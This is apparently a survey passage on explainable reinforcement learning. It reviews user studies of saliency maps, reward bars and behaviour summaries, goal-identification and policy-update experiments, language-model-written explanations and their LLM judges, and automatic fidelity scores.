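The maze agent from earlier sections shows that an explanation can help people predict what an agent will do but still lead them to a bad decision. The agent's update equation matches it perfectly, but few people could use the equation to predict a turn. The rule "it turns to the side the cue indicated" is easier to use. In the long corridor, where the agent turns that way 60 per cent of the time, someone who knows the rule will predict 60 per cent of its turns, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. But if they have to choose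 between this agent and another that finds the reward 75 per cent of the time, and they take the rule at face value, they will choose the maze agent, which is the worse one.

Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work published between 2017 and 2025 and found that it rarely measures whether explanations improve people's decisions. Many researchers rely on ratings instead. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, asked participants whether they felt they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Their answers were positive, but they don't show whether the participants could predict the moves correctly.

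### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game and the score. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much future reward of each type the agent expected from each action, or both.

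Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices. The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

Participants also noticed different things depending on which explanations they had seen. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units, even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned to predict penalties while making random exploratory moves. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

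The predictions were less encouraging. No group got better at predicting during the session. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, the agent just attacked the enemy with the lowest health, but some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

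The way the team scored descriptions may explain why better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Participants got credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, which is true of most reinforcement-learning agents and is not enough to predict which target it will attack.

### Choosing the better agent

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested whether people could pick the better of two agents from summaries of their play. It used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched a five-clip summary of each of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. The clips came from the start of play, from random moments, or from the moments that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm rated most important.

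In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60 per cent of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. These opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

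A second experiment, with 48 participants, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids showing several similar moments. In the hardest comparison, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original version. Participants again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out.

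Researchers later added saliency maps to such clips and tested them on 133 people, who compared three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. The table shows how often participants chose the better agent in each pair.

| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

The better clips made a significant difference when participants did not see the maps. The maps had no significant effect with either kind of clip, although the gain with random clips was close to significant. Most participants who saw the maps did not mention them when justifying their choices. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what to look at.

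Saliency maps did help in an easier test. Greydanus and colleagues showed students two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels added to the screen. After watching ordinary videos, 68 per cent of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball. After watching videos with saliency maps, 68 per cent correctly named the hint pixels. The students always saw the ordinary videos first, so seeing the agents a second time may explain some of the improvement. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the map highlighted a part of the screen that had nothing to do with the game.

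### What newer studies add

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues asked 100 people to identify the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The team had trained four agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

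| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% |

The reward forecast beat guessing mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign alone. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. SARFA often did best in the pixel tests described earlier, though those tests used different agents. The contrast makes sense because a map can be right about the next move but reveal little about the goal behind it.

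Participants were often overconfident. Their more confident answers were more often correct with the videos but more often wrong with descriptions of the next action. How well people said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied users' decisions about whether to accept updates to an agent they help train. In their experiment, 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a small grid world. After each of five rounds, most of them could keep the updated policy or return to the old one. The team warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

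One group compared the agent's policies before and after an update on the board where they had given their corrections. Another group compared them on a board where the policies' scores differed greatly. When an update made the agent worse across 18 test boards, the first group rejected it 42.0 per cent of the time and the second group 72.7 per cent, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. People could play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. The second group was the only one in which those who chose the agent had better agents than those who chose to play themselves.

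Finding the most revealing board with this method requires the correct scores for both policies, and a system with those scores could simply tell the user which policy was better. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead look for states where two agents choose different actions. Their summaries helped people identify the better agent more often than HIGHLIGHTS did.

The newer results mostly confirm the older ones. Well-chosen examples of behaviour help people judge agents, while saliency maps do little for non-experts unless the fault is obvious. The case against relying on participants' ratings is now stronger, although ratings are not always misleading. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the explanations improved both participants' answers and their ratings. Neither Towers's team nor Solomon's retested reward bars, so the evidence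 for combining reward bars with saliency maps still comes largely from Anderson's experiment.

### Why agents make these studies difficult

Studies often ask people to predict an agent's next action, but the agent may have several equally good options or choose at random. Even someone who understood the maze agent completely could predict only 89 per cent of its turns in the short corridor. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore suggests also asking people for the agent's next several actions, the action it considers worst, its goal or its current sub-goal. These questions can be ambiguous too. Towers's participants often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts, which had a partly overlapping strategy.

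Episodes are also too long to show in full. In Amir and Amir's study, HIGHLIGHTS selected five clips, 200 steps in total, from 50 games. Viewers can't tell from such clips how often the events in them happen, and some participants based their choice on a single event.

People also tend to judge an agent by its results. Even with the score hidden, some of Amir and Amir's participants preferred the agent that had cleared more of the board. Good results are weak evidence of how an agent works. For example, the Pong policies that had memorised their moves would have looked skilful to anyone watching.

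An explanation can also increase trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it. A study can detect this only if it includes bad agents, because increased trust in a good agent looks like a success. *ReShap* asks participants to rate their trust in clips of an original policy and a readable one. This can show whether people trust the two policies equally, but not whether either policy deserves that trust. Solomon's design is more informative because some of its updates were harmful.

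### Explanations written by language models

Misplaced trust is a particular concern when a language model writes the explanation, because it can turn a list of numbers into a readable paragraph. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), participants chose which of two explanations they found more helpful. They also saw what the agent did next, so they could check the explanations against its behaviour.

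Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had experts score the explanations instead. They gave each language model a state from cart-pole or a lunar-landing game, the agent's action, and integrated-gradients scores for the features of the state. The prompt also described the physics of the game and common mistakes to avoid. The experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 in two ways:

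- **Soundness:** whether it described the action's effects correctly and connected them to the agent's goal.
- **Fidelity:** whether it mentioned the features with the highest attribution scores.

In the landing game, o1-preview averaged a perfect 2.00 for soundness, GPT-4o 1.05 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 0.48. GPT-4o's score rose to 1.84 when it repeatedly criticised and revised its explanations, and Llama's rose to 1.90 after training on 500 examples per game. Current models are much stronger, so limits in the scoring now matter more than these mistakes.

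A model gets full marks for fidelity if it repeats the features that integrated gradients picks out, even if those features are wrong. The soundness score has a more serious problem when the agent makes a mistake. A model earns a 2 only if it explains how the action helps the agent reach its goal, so it could lose marks for correctly calling the action a mistake but might not for inventing a good reason for it.

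The team also tested whether language models could replace the experts. Three models scored 198 explanations of the landing agent, and the team used the majority score. The models' soundness scores matched the experts' in 76 per cent of cases, but the experts had given 148 of the explanations a 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would have matched them in 75 per cent. On a better measure, which corrects for chance agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, although the paper's abstract gives 0.77.

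The judges recognised 66 per cent of the unsound explanations but gave full marks to more than 18 per cent of them. They correctly classified only 1 of the 12 explanations that the experts considered partly sound. Some errors came from wording. For example, one judge treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". In other cases, fluent writing and a few correct details seem to have hidden vague reasoning. When the team added explanations with deliberate errors, the judges caught 80 per cent of the unsound ones.

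A language model used as a judge can check a text against the facts in its prompt, and these judges ranked the explaining models in roughly the same order as the experts did. But a judge that sees only the attributions can't determine whether they match the network. Its score also doesn't measure whether a person would understand the explanation, which Belouadah's team did not test.

### Scoring methods without people

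Benchmarks such as XRL-Bench use automatic scores to compare explanation methods. The usual fidelity score measures how much an agent's performance changes in the removal test that Cheng and colleagues describe. Such tests are repeatable and need few resources, and a persuasive presentation can't influence their results.

The main objection to fidelity scores is that they measure only how well an explanation matches the agent. A complete list of the network's weights would match perfectly but help almost nobody understand the agent. Even as measures of fidelity, the scores depend on how researchers alter the features, as the tests on Ms. Pac-Man saliency maps showed.

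User studies can't replace these tests, because people may fully understand a wrong explanation and still be convinced by it. Atrey and colleagues reviewed claims based on saliency maps and found that researchers can be misled too. It therefore makes sense to test fidelity first, including on tasks with known answers, such as the addition and subtraction tests for LSTMs, and to run user studies only on the explanations that pass.
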